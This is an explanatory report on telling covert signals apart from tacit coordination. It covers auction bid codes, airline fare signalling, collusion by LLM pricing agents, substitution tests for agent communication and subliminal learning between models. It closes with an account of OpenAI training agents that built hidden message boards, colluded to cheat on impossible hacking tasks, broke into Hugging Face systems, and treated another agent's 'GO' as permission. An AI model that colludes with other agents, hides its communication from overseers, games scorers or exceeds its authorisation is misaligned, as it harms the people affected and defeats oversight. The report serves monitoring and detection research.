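NextWave gave up Toledo, although the department says NextWave would have paid more for it, and Omnipoint left the other two licences to NextWave. No court tested this account, because Omnipoint settled without admitting anything. Cramton and Schwartz counted the same exchange among their 37 bouts, but their study doesn't independently confirm the account, because it grew out of advising the department.

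In another case, the signal's receiver, High Plains, reported it by asking the FCC to disqualify Mercury for putting market numbers in its bids. In *Mercury PCS II, LLC*, the FCC found Mercury apparently liable for a $650,000 penalty.

The FCC then introduced click-box bidding, in which firms choose from a menu of amounts, typically nine. Three freely chosen digits can carry up to about 10 bits, and identifying one of 493 markets takes about 9. A choice among nine amounts carries at most 3.2 bits, so a single bid amount could no longer identify a market.

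Firms could still retaliate without a code. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe an example from 2006. Cavalier Wireless bid for Hawaii, which T-Mobile had held for about 60 rounds. T-Mobile immediately bid for Columbia, Missouri, a Cavalier market that it bid for at no other time in the auction. Cavalier took Columbia back and never bid for Hawaii again.

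In its 2008 auction, the FCC also hid the bidders' names until the end. Bajari and Yeo searched the 2006 and 2008 auctions for retaliation. By their strictest criteria, they found 38 bouts in 2006 and 17 in 2008. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so the rate fell by about four-fifths, from 2.3 to 0.5 bouts per thousand bids.

The 17 bouts also suggest how often the search produces false positives. A firm can hardly retaliate against a rival it can't identify, so many of the 17 were probably coincidences. If all of them were, and coincidences were equally common in 2006, about eight of that year's 38 bouts would be coincidences too. But the licences and bidders differed between the auctions. Bajari and Yeo say their statistics do not prove collusion, and that they know of no foolproof method "short of a wiretap or other physical evidence".

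### The airline fare case

In 1992 the government accused eight US airlines of negotiating through a shared fare database. Two settled at once, and the other six settled in March 1994 along with the database's operator, the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. The company sent each airline's fare changes to the other airlines and to travel agents' booking systems. Each fare could have a first ticket date (when it was due to go on sale), a last ticket date, and footnotes with codes such as "A" or "32".

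According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), an airline that wanted higher fares would list them with a first ticket date in the future, so it lost no customers in the meantime. Other airlines could accept by listing the same increase with the same date, or make a counterproposal. The airlines kept postponing the date until all the significant competitors agreed. The department identified more than 50 such agreements. An economist estimated that one of them cost travellers at least $11 million in 29 of the roughly 400 markets it affected.

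In the department's detailed example, American offered discounts on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago. Delta extended the discounts to all its flights on the route. American matched Delta, but set a last ticket date only a few days away. It also listed the same fares, with the same date and footnote code, between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. Delta then restricted its discount to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before that date. The price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by as much as $138 for many travellers.

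Ticket dates could in principle have helped customers plan, but they were wrong 54% of the time. Travel agents' booking systems did not display the footnote codes, so the codes could not have been meant for customers. The department also had the airlines' internal documents. A Delta employee had called American's Dallas–Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation", which is direct evidence that Delta had understood the message. A Continental employee had explained that ticket dates let airlines delay an increase until every carrier cooperated.

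The airlines settled without a trial or an admission, so again no court weighed this evidence. The settlement banned first ticket dates, empty footnotes and different footnote codes with identical contents, and restricted last ticket dates. Each airline could still consider its rivals' public fares when setting its own. The department accepted that some coordination was inevitable in an industry with few competitors on each route, and aimed to remove the means of negotiating.

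### High prices without messages

Pricing algorithms can reach high prices without exchanging coded messages. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that builds a table of the reward to expect from each action in each situation. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, and when one cut its price, the others responded with cuts that faded over several periods. The programs saw only past prices, and nobody had told them to collude.

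Sceptics doubted that real firms would use such programs, which need long, costly training and can be exploited by competitors. A firm can use a language model without that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language-model agents in charge of competing firms and told each, in everyday language, to maximise long-term profit. After each period the agents saw both prices and their own sales. They had no other means of communication, and their instructions did not mention collusion or that the rival was an AI.

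The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that differed only in the last few lines of the opening paragraph. In one set, they reminded the agent to focus on long-term profit, and in the other, they told it that lower prices could increase sales. Both sets led to high prices, but profits under the first came close to those of a monopolist who owned both firms. Fish and colleagues later also found high prices with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

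The researchers also tested whether fear of a price war helped keep prices high. They reset a session to an earlier point, replaced the agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars from another session, and let the session continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The written reasoning therefore affected the price, but the test doesn't show that the rival would have started a price war.

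Later work found that the result depends heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some set-ups led to near-monopoly prices and others to competitive ones. Agents that received summarised price histories and could see their rivals' prices were among those that priced competitively, so more information about a rival doesn't always make coordination easier. Language-model firms can also divide up markets, as the spectrum bidders did. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which firms with persistent memory came to specialise in different products without communicating directly.

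### Collusion or a failure to compete

Economists disagree about whether such results are collusion. In the usual theory of collusion, firms keep prices high because each expects the others to punish it for undercutting them. But prices can also stay high because the firms have not learned that undercutting would be profitable.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) examines a common, simple method in which a firm estimates demand from its own past prices and sales, then picks the price that looks best. Suppose two firms happen to raise their prices together. Neither loses many customers to the other, so each may conclude that customers hardly care about price and raise its price again. Both can end up charging more than the competitive price, even though neither punishes or even considers its rival.

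Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test to distinguish these explanations. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period, and compare its rival's next price in the two versions. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference should come from the cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and the experimenters force one down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, which counts as a response of 1.

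A firm that only wants to maximise its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut in this market, so a response above zero doesn't by itself show punishment. Tran and Yu therefore looked for a larger response that also makes the cut unprofitable. Q-learning programs passed this test, cutting their prices by 1.3 times as much as the rival that deviated. That supports Calvano and colleagues' interpretation for this market. In a simulated financial market, however, Q-learning programs came close to the cartel outcome without reacting to deviations. Tran and Yu traced this to a learning error that made the programs abandon aggressive trades too early.

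They also trained a small language model against two different rivals, then paired each trained version with a copy of itself. They measured outcomes with an index:

$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{observed value}-\text{competitive value}}{\text{monopoly value}-\text{competitive value}}$$

An index of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

| Rival during training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a forced cut |
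|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Cheats by undercutting | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The two pairs look the same from prices and profits alone. Agents in the first pair keep prices high but ignore a price cut, so cheating would be profitable, while those in the second match the cut and make cheating unprofitable. The table shows one training run of each kind. Only four of nine runs against the cheating rival produced this enforcement, and even then small cuts were still profitable. Tran and Yu consider the enforcement a by-product, because the agent learned to match cuts when doing so was profitable against a cheating rival. The agent's price cuts deter a rival but may not exist for that purpose, so they don't clearly meet this report's definition of a signal.

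Among nine language models that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched forced cuts almost exactly, but only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel. Its average price index was 1.23, above the monopoly level, but its profit index was 0.27, so it was probably overpricing in many sessions. Another model's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98 when the researchers multiplied all the amounts of money by ten. Changing the currency unit shouldn't affect a real strategy, so this model was probably anchoring on the numbers in its prompt. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. An agent's written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence than the Continental employee's memo, unless the agent's actions match what it wrote.

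### What separates a signal from tacit coordination

Investigators can't tell from matched prices whether firms are signalling or coordinating tacitly, without any message. A firm's response to a rival's price doesn't settle the question either, since competing firms respond to each other all the time. Investigators had better evidence in the auction and airline cases because the suspected messages contained details that the transactions didn't need.

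A bid needs an amount, but the amount doesn't need to end in another market's number, and a fare doesn't need an empty footnote. If a detail has no use other than signalling, innocent explanations for it are much weaker, though a signature like GTE's shows that some remain. An investigator can check whether the detail also appears when there is nothing to negotiate, just as biologists checked whether bumblebees left the same footprints away from flowers.

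The response should also depend on the detail. NextWave stopped bidding for Toledo after Omnipoint had put Toledo's number into bids for two other licences. This is suggestive, but Omnipoint had also raised the price of Toledo, and its bids would have looked like retaliation even without the number. We can't tell from the record whether NextWave responded to the number, the higher price or the apparent retaliation.

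Concealing the final digits of each bid would help separate the effect of the code from that of ordinary competitive pressure. Suppose the FCC had published each bid rounded down to the nearest thousand dollars. NextWave would have seen bids of $513,000 and $67,000, which put the same pressure on it but no longer identified Toledo. If rivals gave way less often under this rule, the code must have mattered. Hiding whole bids would be much weaker evidence, because it would also stop firms from responding to ordinary competition. The FCC's own changes were broader. Click-box bidding removed the codes but also limited the choice of amounts, and hiding names made every kind of retaliation harder.

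A monitor of AI agents could round the times at which one agent's results reach another, or strip unnecessary details from shared files, while leaving the useful content intact. It should compare the agents' responses with and without these changes many times, because responses vary from run to run and a single difference could easily be chance. When Tran and Yu ran the models themselves, two identical copies of a market, with no forced cut in either, produced the same answers in 94% to 98% of calls. Through OpenAI's interface, the copies matched in only 23% to 45% of calls.

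### Why copies of one model are harder to judge

Rival firms usually have different managers, costs and plans, so identical behaviour needs some explanation. But two copies of a model with the same instructions may choose the same price because they share the same tendencies. When Tran and Yu trained a small model against its own copies in the pricing game, it learned to charge its cost plus half a unit, whatever its rival did. Two such copies would charge the same price every period, and a correlation between their prices would not be evidence of communication.

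Pairing an agent with a copy of itself can also make coordination look more stable than it is. The agents in the first row of the table would not punish cheating, but this stays hidden as long as each faces a copy that never cheats. Pairing the agent with a different model, or forcing a price cut as Tran and Yu did, would reveal it.

Even a detail with no apparent use is weaker evidence of signalling when the agents are copies of the same model. If two rival firms both started ending their bids in 444, an investigator would suspect an arrangement, but two copies might share that habit from training. A simple check is to run one copy alone and see whether the pattern persists. In Tran and Yu's simulated financial market, one model's trades looked like a cartel's, but it traded the same way when it had no rival to collude with.

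## Laboratory experiments with AI agents

Researchers who study AI agents can rerun an interaction with one action changed, which an antitrust investigator can't do with an auction. Much of the method comes from an experiment with small neural networks that seemed to communicate, although the messages they received almost never affected what they did.

### Signalling without listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of networks by reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that earn a reward. In each round, both agents saw a table of payoffs. One agent sent a symbol, the other replied with one, and both then chose an action at the same time. The symbols carried no penalty and had no preset meaning. The payoffs changed at random every round, so each agent could benefit from knowing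 what the other would do.

Lowe and colleagues introduced the distinction between positive signalling (informative messages) and positive listening (messages that change the receiver's behaviour). They measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In the smallest game, with two actions and four symbols, this was about 0.2 nats out of a possible 0.69, compared with 0.001 for random messages, so by this measure the agents' messages carried information about what they would do next.

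The researchers then trained new pairs of agents, but replaced every symbol with a random one before delivery so that neither agent's messages could influence the other. The score was still 0.198, compared with 0.202 when the symbols were left intact, and the rewards hardly differed.

The signalling arose because each agent's network used the same internal layers to choose its action and its symbol. Those layers learned to sort situations by the action they called for, so the symbol came to depend on the action too. This happened even when training never adjusted the part of the network that produced the symbols (a score of 0.171). When the researchers gave each agent a separate network for its symbols, the score fell to 0.028. The symbols revealed the agent's plans, but not because of any effect they had on the other agent.

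The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks to predict an agent's action, and these did about as well without the agent's message because the payoff table already contained the useful information.

A language-model agent's pace may similarly reveal its plans, because the same computation produces its decisions, wording and pace. This could happen even if no other agent has ever responded to its pace.

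### Causal influence

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). The experimenter stops a round just before the receiver acts, gives it each possible message in turn, and records how its choice changes:

$$CIC=\sum_{m}p(m)\sum_{a}p(a\mid m)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid m)}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender would send message $m$, $p(a\mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ when the experimenter gives it $m$, and $p(a)$ is the average of that probability over the messages. The experimenter then averages the result over many rounds. The measure is again mutual information, but because the experimenter sets the message, a common cause can't produce a link between message and action.

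Suppose A sends each of two symbols half the time, and B chooses left 90% of the time after one symbol and 10% of the time after the other. The causal influence of communication (CIC) is then 0.37 nats. If B chooses left 60% of the time whatever the symbol, CIC is zero.

The causal influence of communication (CIC) was within 2% of its value for a message with no effect in 89% of test rounds in the smallest game and 99.9% in the largest. This baseline should be zero, but in the published figures it equals the logarithm of the number of symbols, so only the amount by which CIC exceeds it is meaningful. In the smallest game, CIC exceeded the baseline by about 0.02 nats on average.

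Comparing different messages within a single round matters because correlations across many rounds can miss their effect. Suppose A always announces its action truthfully and B always chooses the best reply. The best reply depends on the payoffs, which vary between rounds, so over a thousand rounds B may choose left half the time after either announcement. A's messages and B's actions would then be uncorrelated, even though B used every message. A monitor that only correlates A's slowdowns with B's next tool call could miss a signal for the same reason. It would have to compare what B does in the same situation with and without the slowdown.

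Cutting the channel and checking whether performance drops is a less reliable test. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so an agent used to receiving messages may do worse without them even if they contained nothing useful.

Later researchers adopted the distinction. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) repeats that signalling does not guarantee listening, since the receiver may ignore even a very informative message. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" as well. A single message that changes the receiver's behaviour in any way meets the formal definition, even if it only confuses the receiver.

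### Number strings between game players

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, looked for signalling between language-model agents that could communicate only through a string of numbers. Pairs of agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played four games in which each agent either cooperated or didn't. In Harmony, cooperating is always the better choice, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is always the worse one. In Stag Hunt, an agent does best to copy its partner, and in Snowdrift, to do the opposite. Each agent had instructions to be either cooperative or selfish, and no agent knew its partner's type.

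In the main condition, Buscemi and colleagues told the agents to communicate by writing exactly ten numbers each round, but didn't assign the numbers any meaning. In one control, the agents wrote ten numbers with no communicative purpose. In another, a random number generator supplied the numbers. These three conditions each had a decimal and a hexadecimal version. Other agents communicated in English or not at all. For every combination of game, condition and pair of personalities, the researchers ran 50 one-round games and 20 ten-round games.

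Entropy measures how varied the numbers were, on a scale from 0 (the same number every time) to 1 (all numbers equally common). The ranges below cover the four games.

| Source of the numbers | One-round games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to communicate, decimal | 0.39–0.54 | 0.21–0.62 |
| Agents told to communicate, hexadecimal | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.89 |
| Agents given no purpose, either notation | 0.96 | 0.94–0.95 |
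| Random number generator, either notation | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99 |

Agents that had to communicate in decimals used a few numbers repeatedly. In the Harmony game, 5 made up 65% of the numbers in one-round games and 83% in ten-round games. Each agent gets a payoff of 5 when both cooperate, and most of the other common decimals also came from the payoff tables. An agent that wrote 5 may have been proposing cooperation or repeating a number from its instructions.

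Low entropy fits both explanations. Lowe and colleagues had already pointed out that entropy measures neither signalling nor listening. An agent that wrote 5 every time would have an entropy of zero and tell its partner nothing. In their smallest game, the trained agents' messages had an entropy of 1.12 nats, compared with 1.39 for random symbols, even though the agents almost never listened.

The effects on cooperation give little sign that the numbers worked as messages. In one-round Snowdrift, the type of communication made no discernible difference, and in Harmony it made very little. In Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs with one cooperative and one selfish agent cooperated less when they communicated in decimals or English. By the last round of the ten-round versions, such pairs cooperated most when they used English. Numbers meant as communication generally led to about as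 much cooperation as random ones.

Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation changed from round to round. The pattern under communicative decimals had a correlation of 0.486 with the pattern under English. The correlation with English was between 0.114 and 0.374 for numbers without a communicative purpose, and 0.435 for pairs that exchanged nothing. The researchers take the difference between the two kinds of numbers as evidence that the communicative ones partly supported coordination. This evidence is weak, because communicative decimals scored only 0.05 higher than no exchange, while two control conditions that differed only in notation were 0.26 apart.

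A direct test would have given an agent the ten numbers its partner wrote in another game, where the partner went on to make the opposite choice. Without such a swap, the experiment shows that the instruction to communicate gave the numbers structure, but not that the numbers influenced the agents that received them. It also can't show whether agents would signal without being told to.

### Replacing the message

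Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, ran this kind of swap on language-model agents that exchange internal states instead of text. Developers build such channels deliberately because internal states can hold more information than words. The channels therefore aren't covert, but people can't read them, and better results when a message is sent don't prove that the receiver used its content.

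They therefore compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the sender's message about the current problem, and with a message of similar length about a different problem. The differences below are in percentage points, for models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Model and task | Total effect of the message | Effect of a message about another problem | Added by the right content |
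|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, competition maths | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| 8B, competition maths | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| 4B, word problems | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| 8B, word problems | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

In competition maths, more than half of the benefit remained when the message was about the wrong problem. In word problems, the message seemed to have no effect on the smaller model because receiving any message hurt its performance, and the right content made up for most of that harm. The samples were small, and the 6.7-point figure comes from 60 problems, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 12.5.

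Zhang and Emu also had the receiver produce a message for itself with the same amount of computation. On word problems with the smaller model, this worked at least as well as the sender's message, within the margin of error, so the receiver may not have needed another agent. If agent B improves after reading agent A's notes, a monitor could similarly check whether B improves as much after writing its own notes.

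The experimenters also checked the replacement procedure by swapping the original message for an identical copy, in which case the measured effect must be zero. Without this check, a disturbance caused by the monitoring equipment might be mistaken for a response to the signal.

Changing what the sender knows gives more specific evidence of signalling. In an experiment described in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers replaced the sender's fact with a new one. The receiver's answer changed in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it changed to match the new fact. The second figure is more convincing because confusion could also change an answer but would seldom produce the matching one. With no message, the receiver was right only 8.6% of the time.

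On a set of natural questions, the correct message raised the receiver's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.8%, while a message produced for a different question lowered it to 46.8%. A monitor that measured only the eight-point gain would badly underestimate how much the receiver relied on the messages.

When agents communicate in text, an experimenter can change a single conclusion. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), researchers reversed a message's conclusion without changing its citations, its step-by-step format, or the receiver's own evidence. The receiver's answer tended to follow the reversed conclusion. When the researchers changed only the answer line and one sentence, the effect was statistically significant in four of the nine combinations they tested. A smaller edit shows more precisely what the receiver responds to, but it may have a weaker effect and require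 more trials.

### Testing a signal hidden in wording

Dineen and colleagues applied these tests to a covert signal carried by wording. The sender knew which of four network connections was malicious but had instructions to keep this confidential and to write an update about a public report. The receiver then chose a connection to block. After ten games between agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the researchers tested each receiver on 16 final decisions.

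| What the receiver had | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| The sender's update and the history of their exchanges | 98.8% |
| A standard reply and the history | 27.5% |
| The sender's update without the history | 26.2% |
| Nothing to go on (chance) | 25% |

The standard reply was the same for every connection, so the drop to 27.5% shows that the receiver needed the sender's own update. The result without the history shows that the update alone did not reveal the secret, even to the same model. When Dineen and colleagues then substituted updates that the sender had written for a different connection, the receiver switched to that connection in all 160 decisions.

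These tests establish both signalling and listening, and there is also a good case for a signal in the full sense. The public report was the same whichever connection was malicious, so there was no innocent reason for the update to vary with the secret. Both agents also benefited from the variation, because they scored only when the receiver chose correctly.

The 160 decisions are not fully independent, because they come from ten games between copies of one model. In one game with a different sender, Claude Opus 5, the receiver identified 13 of 16 connections without the history. A monitor therefore can't rule out covert signalling just because a newcomer can also read the message.

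An operator could repeat all of these tests on its own agents if it had saved the receiver's state and a record of what the sender knew when it wrote each message. Without that record, the operator couldn't choose a substitute message that should lead the receiver to a different answer.

### Shared expectations between copies

Two copies of a model may be able to interpret each other's signals without any earlier contact. Dineen and colleagues asked fresh copies of Sol, separately, to match four values with four descriptions of the weather. Copies in the sender's role and copies in the receiver's role favoured the same order. A receiver with no history got every value right from the start when the sender followed this order, and every value wrong when the researchers gave the sender a conflicting one. Guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time in both cases, so getting every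 value wrong was as informative as getting every value right.

Agreement in a questionnaire doesn't always carry over to a task. With compass directions, senders and receivers agreed completely when the researchers asked them separately, but their accuracy at the start of the game was well short of perfect.

A substitution test gives a positive result in such cases, because the receiver follows whichever description it gets. When the monitor removes the history, the receiver's accuracy falls to chance if it depends on earlier exchanges, but not if it depends on shared expectations. Codes based on shared expectations are therefore easier to find, since a monitor can show the messages to a fresh copy of the receiver's model and see what it infers.

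Copies of a model can also agree without trying to. Aharon and colleagues gave models and people the same questions under different instructions. When told just to pick an answer, the models agreed with one another more than the people did. The gap narrowed when both were told to coordinate. Strong agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that they are even trying to coordinate.

More reasoning didn't make the models better at coordinating. The logs of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, often contained long deliberations that ended in a simple rule, such as taking the first option on the list. Where agents choose from a list, a monitor could shuffle the options separately for each agent. This would eliminate agreement based on position, but a message that identified the option by its content would still work.

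### Subliminal learning

Copies of a model can also affect each other through training. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Experimenters instruct a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers and use the rest to train a student model that starts from the same base model as the teacher. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says owl.

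According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), Cloud and colleagues also found the effect with computer code and written reasoning as carriers. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images, though the strength of the effect varied a lot between animals and models.

Researchers have disagreed about whether the effect depends on one training method. Many developers fine-tune models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The add-on's rank sets how many directions it can change the model in. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights.

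Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison but tuned the learning rate separately for each rank. The effect now grew stronger as the rank fell, and the peak at intermediate ranks disappeared. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trainable. Training on more lists strengthened the effect. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in a small model with all the weights trainable, so it isn't just an artifact of LoRA.

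Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on context. They trained one student on lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, under a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen. The effect also depends on the question. Feng and colleagues trained students that answered "Qwen" when asked to name a favourite animal, yet kept mentioning the teacher's animal in replies to everyday questions. An auditor who asks one question in one setting could easily miss the trait.

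Results from Cloud and colleagues suggested that the teacher and student had to share a base model. Tang and colleagues tested this with small open models whose training history they knew. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every untreated control student.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
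| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

All four shares are well above chance, so the effect does not require a shared base, though a shared base makes it far stronger.

Tang and colleagues also tested which features of the lists carry the preference. They replaced the numbers with random draws that preserved only how often the teacher used each number, based on the first number in each list. These artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in the Pythia family of models, but only 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. A monitor that compared number frequencies with those of an untreated copy might therefore detect the influence in Pythia but miss most of it in OLMo, where order may matter more. As with covert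 network traffic, the monitor would need a second test for order.

A model's ability to pass on a preference can also differ from its ability to acquire one. One version of Pythia, saved partway through its original training, passed a stronger preference to later versions than to a copy of itself. A developer that tests a model only on copies of itself could therefore underestimate its influence on other models.

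### Signal, cue or leak?

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly alters the numbers it chooses. Training shifts the student in the same direction because this helps it predict those numbers, and the student acquires the love of owls as a result. Part of the direction is specific to each model, which would explain why the effect is weaker when the teacher and student are different models. Other researchers attribute subliminal learning to links between words and numbers inside the model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely.

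On either account, the teacher would write the same numbers if there were no student, so its lists are a leak rather than a signal, and they act as a cue in the student's training. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that students may acquire a related trait as well as, or instead of, the teacher's own. This would be expected if traits overlap inside the model, but a message garbled by noise could have the same effect.

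The leak could become a signal if a person or an agent selected outputs for training *because* they would pass on a trait. The selection would then exist for its effect on the student. The data might look the same either way, so a monitor would need to know how and why the outputs were selected. The stand-in test that Anwar and colleagues proposed probably wouldn't help, because a stand-in with the same base model would pick up the trait from the same training, leaving no gap between it and the suspected receiver.

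Subliminal learning works only through training, typically on thousands of examples. Reading another agent's numbers during a task doesn't change an agent's weights, so the risk arises when a company trains new models on its agents' output.

### What laboratory designs cannot show

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the agents a reason to pass information or a channel for doing so. Buscemi and colleagues told their agents to communicate, and Zhang and Emu studied a channel that developers had built for that purpose. Dineen and colleagues told the sender to keep the secret but rewarded both agents when the receiver found it. These experiments help show what agents can do and which tests reveal it, but not how often agents signal covertly in ordinary work, where nobody has asked them to and the incentives may be weaker. Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment with a shared store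 came closer to ordinary conditions, but the experimenters had still split one calculation between two agents.

Researchers need many runs to estimate a low rate of signalling. If they find no signalling in 300 ordinary runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is still about 1%. At that rate, a company that starts 100,000 runs a day would have 1,000 cases a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 runs without a case. The researchers would also need a test that reliably recognises a signal, and tasks that resemble the company's own, because a rate measured on coding tasks might not hold for purchasing or research.

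The choice of carrier also limits the results. These experiments used symbols, numbers, wording and internal states, all of which reach the receiver exactly as the sender produced them. A language model's delays, unlike its words, depend partly on the hardware and on what else is running, and the receiver may not notice a delay unless a tool gives it the time. Timing and resource use are therefore likely to be slower and noisier channels for current agents, but the 98.8% accuracy with wording cannot be used to estimate by how much.

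The tests should carry over more easily than the results. To test timing, an experimenter could deliver agent A's messages unchanged, but with the delays recorded in another run in which A knew something different. She could then check whether agent B's choices follow the words or the delays. To test resource use, she could switch A off and replay its processor load from that other run.

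## Incidents and containment tests at AI developers

In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another, although nobody had told them to communicate or given them a channel. By July, about 1,200 agents were using a message board they had built. OpenAI staff came across this activity several times before they understood its importance.

### How the message boards formed

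OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what each agent can reach. Many agents need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package store, a server that fetches software and keeps copies for reuse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note left in this store to 12 May. According to the accompanying technical report, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a request in the store. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own.

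On 4 July the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it over the next few days, which also wiped the board. The company restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had a new board, where they wrote messages in directory names.

Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the second board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

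Most of these agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat and found other agents doing the same. About 700 of them later broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly hoping to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work.

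### From cue to signal

The agents could detect one another before any of them tried to communicate. Wijk and colleagues explain that each agent could notice what others were downloading because the package store did not separate its users. These download traces were cues, because an agent downloads a package to use it, whether or not other agents exist.

The agent that founded the main July board first created directories to find out what the store allowed. About seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the store. It realised that it could ask them for help by writing a request in a directory name, and created its first directory meant for other agents to read. Its written reasoning records this change of purpose, and is far better evidence of why it acted than biologists can get from an animal.

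OpenAI had seen similar behaviour during training. Agents often left notes in shared systems for their own later use, or just to test the system. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they could use the same place to collaborate. OpenAI believes this behaviour came from training in which some agents had an official tool for working together, and that further training reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but without a comparison run in which receiving agents never responded, we can't tell whether their responses caused the rise.

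There is a strong case for calling the directory names signals, because they contained results and requests that depended on what the sender knew, and other agents acted on them. After the founding agent passed on its notes, its successor reasoned that it could skip a check the founding agent had already done. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the agent that had stopped treated this as permission and continued.

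Some agents set up scripts to send information to the board after they had finished. One reasoned that it would never see the result but that the information would help its peers. These messages can't be explained as notes to self, because they arrived only after the sender had stopped.

Substitution tests could have strengthened this evidence. An experimenter would restore the hesitating agent to the moment before it read "GO", leave the message out, and see whether it still continued. But Wijk and colleagues could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents on the board, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

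The agents used many abbreviations but wrote in ordinary language. They had hidden the place where they communicated, but anyone who listed the directories could read the messages. On 13 July some began adding cryptographic signatures because any agent could post under another's name, but these only helped to prove who wrote a message and didn't conceal it. The case is closer to the stigmergy of ants and termites, which coordinate through traces left in their surroundings, than to steganography. It is therefore little evidence of how hard it would be to detect a code hidden in innocent-looking text or timing.

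### Patterns that were not messages

Some patterns on the board would have misled an observer who saw only the agents' activity. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, which could look like a coordinated withdrawal. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down, because the agents had not discussed a moment when many of them would run out of budget together. The shutdown would then be a common cause, like the backup that slows one agent and disrupts another.

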